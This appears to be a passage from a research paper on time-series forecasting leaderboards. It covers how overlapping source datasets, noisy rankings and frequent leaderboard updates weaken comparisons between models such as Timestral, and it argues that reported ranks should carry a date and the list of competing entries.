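Leaderboards share data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if their datasets were independent. Nine of fev-bench's 39 source families also appear in GIFT-Eval by name, and five more may overlap. Seven of the 27 tasks in Chronos Benchmark II share a source with GIFT-Eval. A model that does well on Electricity can therefore benefit on more than one leaderboard. When Sikder and Pillutla removed the 14 families that overlap or may overlap from fev-bench, the benchmark still did not separate any adjacent models in its top ten, and the smallest gap in win rate it could resolve grew from 7.5 to 10.4 points.

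A model's rank can differ considerably between leaderboards. In November 2026, Timestral was 11th on GIFT-Eval, third on TIME and fourth on fev-bench. On each leaderboard it could not be distinguished from the entries directly above and below it, so the difference between 11th and third is hard to interpret.

New data can also change the rankings. *LiveHouse-TS* reports that models rank very differently on its live data than on static benchmarks, and suggests that good results on static benchmarks may not carry over to practice. That may be right, but *LiveHouse-TS* also uses different datasets and error measures, and has far fewer sources than GIFT-Eval. With only 17 datasets, some closely matched models would change places by chance.

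The records also go out of date quickly. Sikder and Pillutla based their main GIFT-Eval results on a copy from 7 September 2026. Over the next ten weeks, 38 more updates to the leaderboard reversed another eight pairs in the top ten. Seven of those reversals were between limix_moe and EXAONE-Forecast-Agent, which swapped places as other entries arrived. The number of entries rose from 128 to 170, and the median gap between neighbours fell to 0.48 places. With a resolution of 17.3 places, the ratio of resolution to median gap had risen from 7.5 to 36.

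Some of that increase comes from measuring in rank places. One place means less when there are more entries, and a group of similar entries can put many places between two others on a single task. A mean rank of 20 in September doesn't represent the same accuracy as a mean rank of 20 in November, so a mean rank needs a date and a list of the other entries.

*TW3Cast* (2026) describes a system that chooses among fine-tuned foundation models. To rank it, its developers downloaded every results file from GIFT-Eval on 14 September 2026, kept the 129 entries with results on all 97 tasks, and added their own system. They give the date of every rank they report and release the downloaded files, so others can recalculate the ranking with the same competitors.
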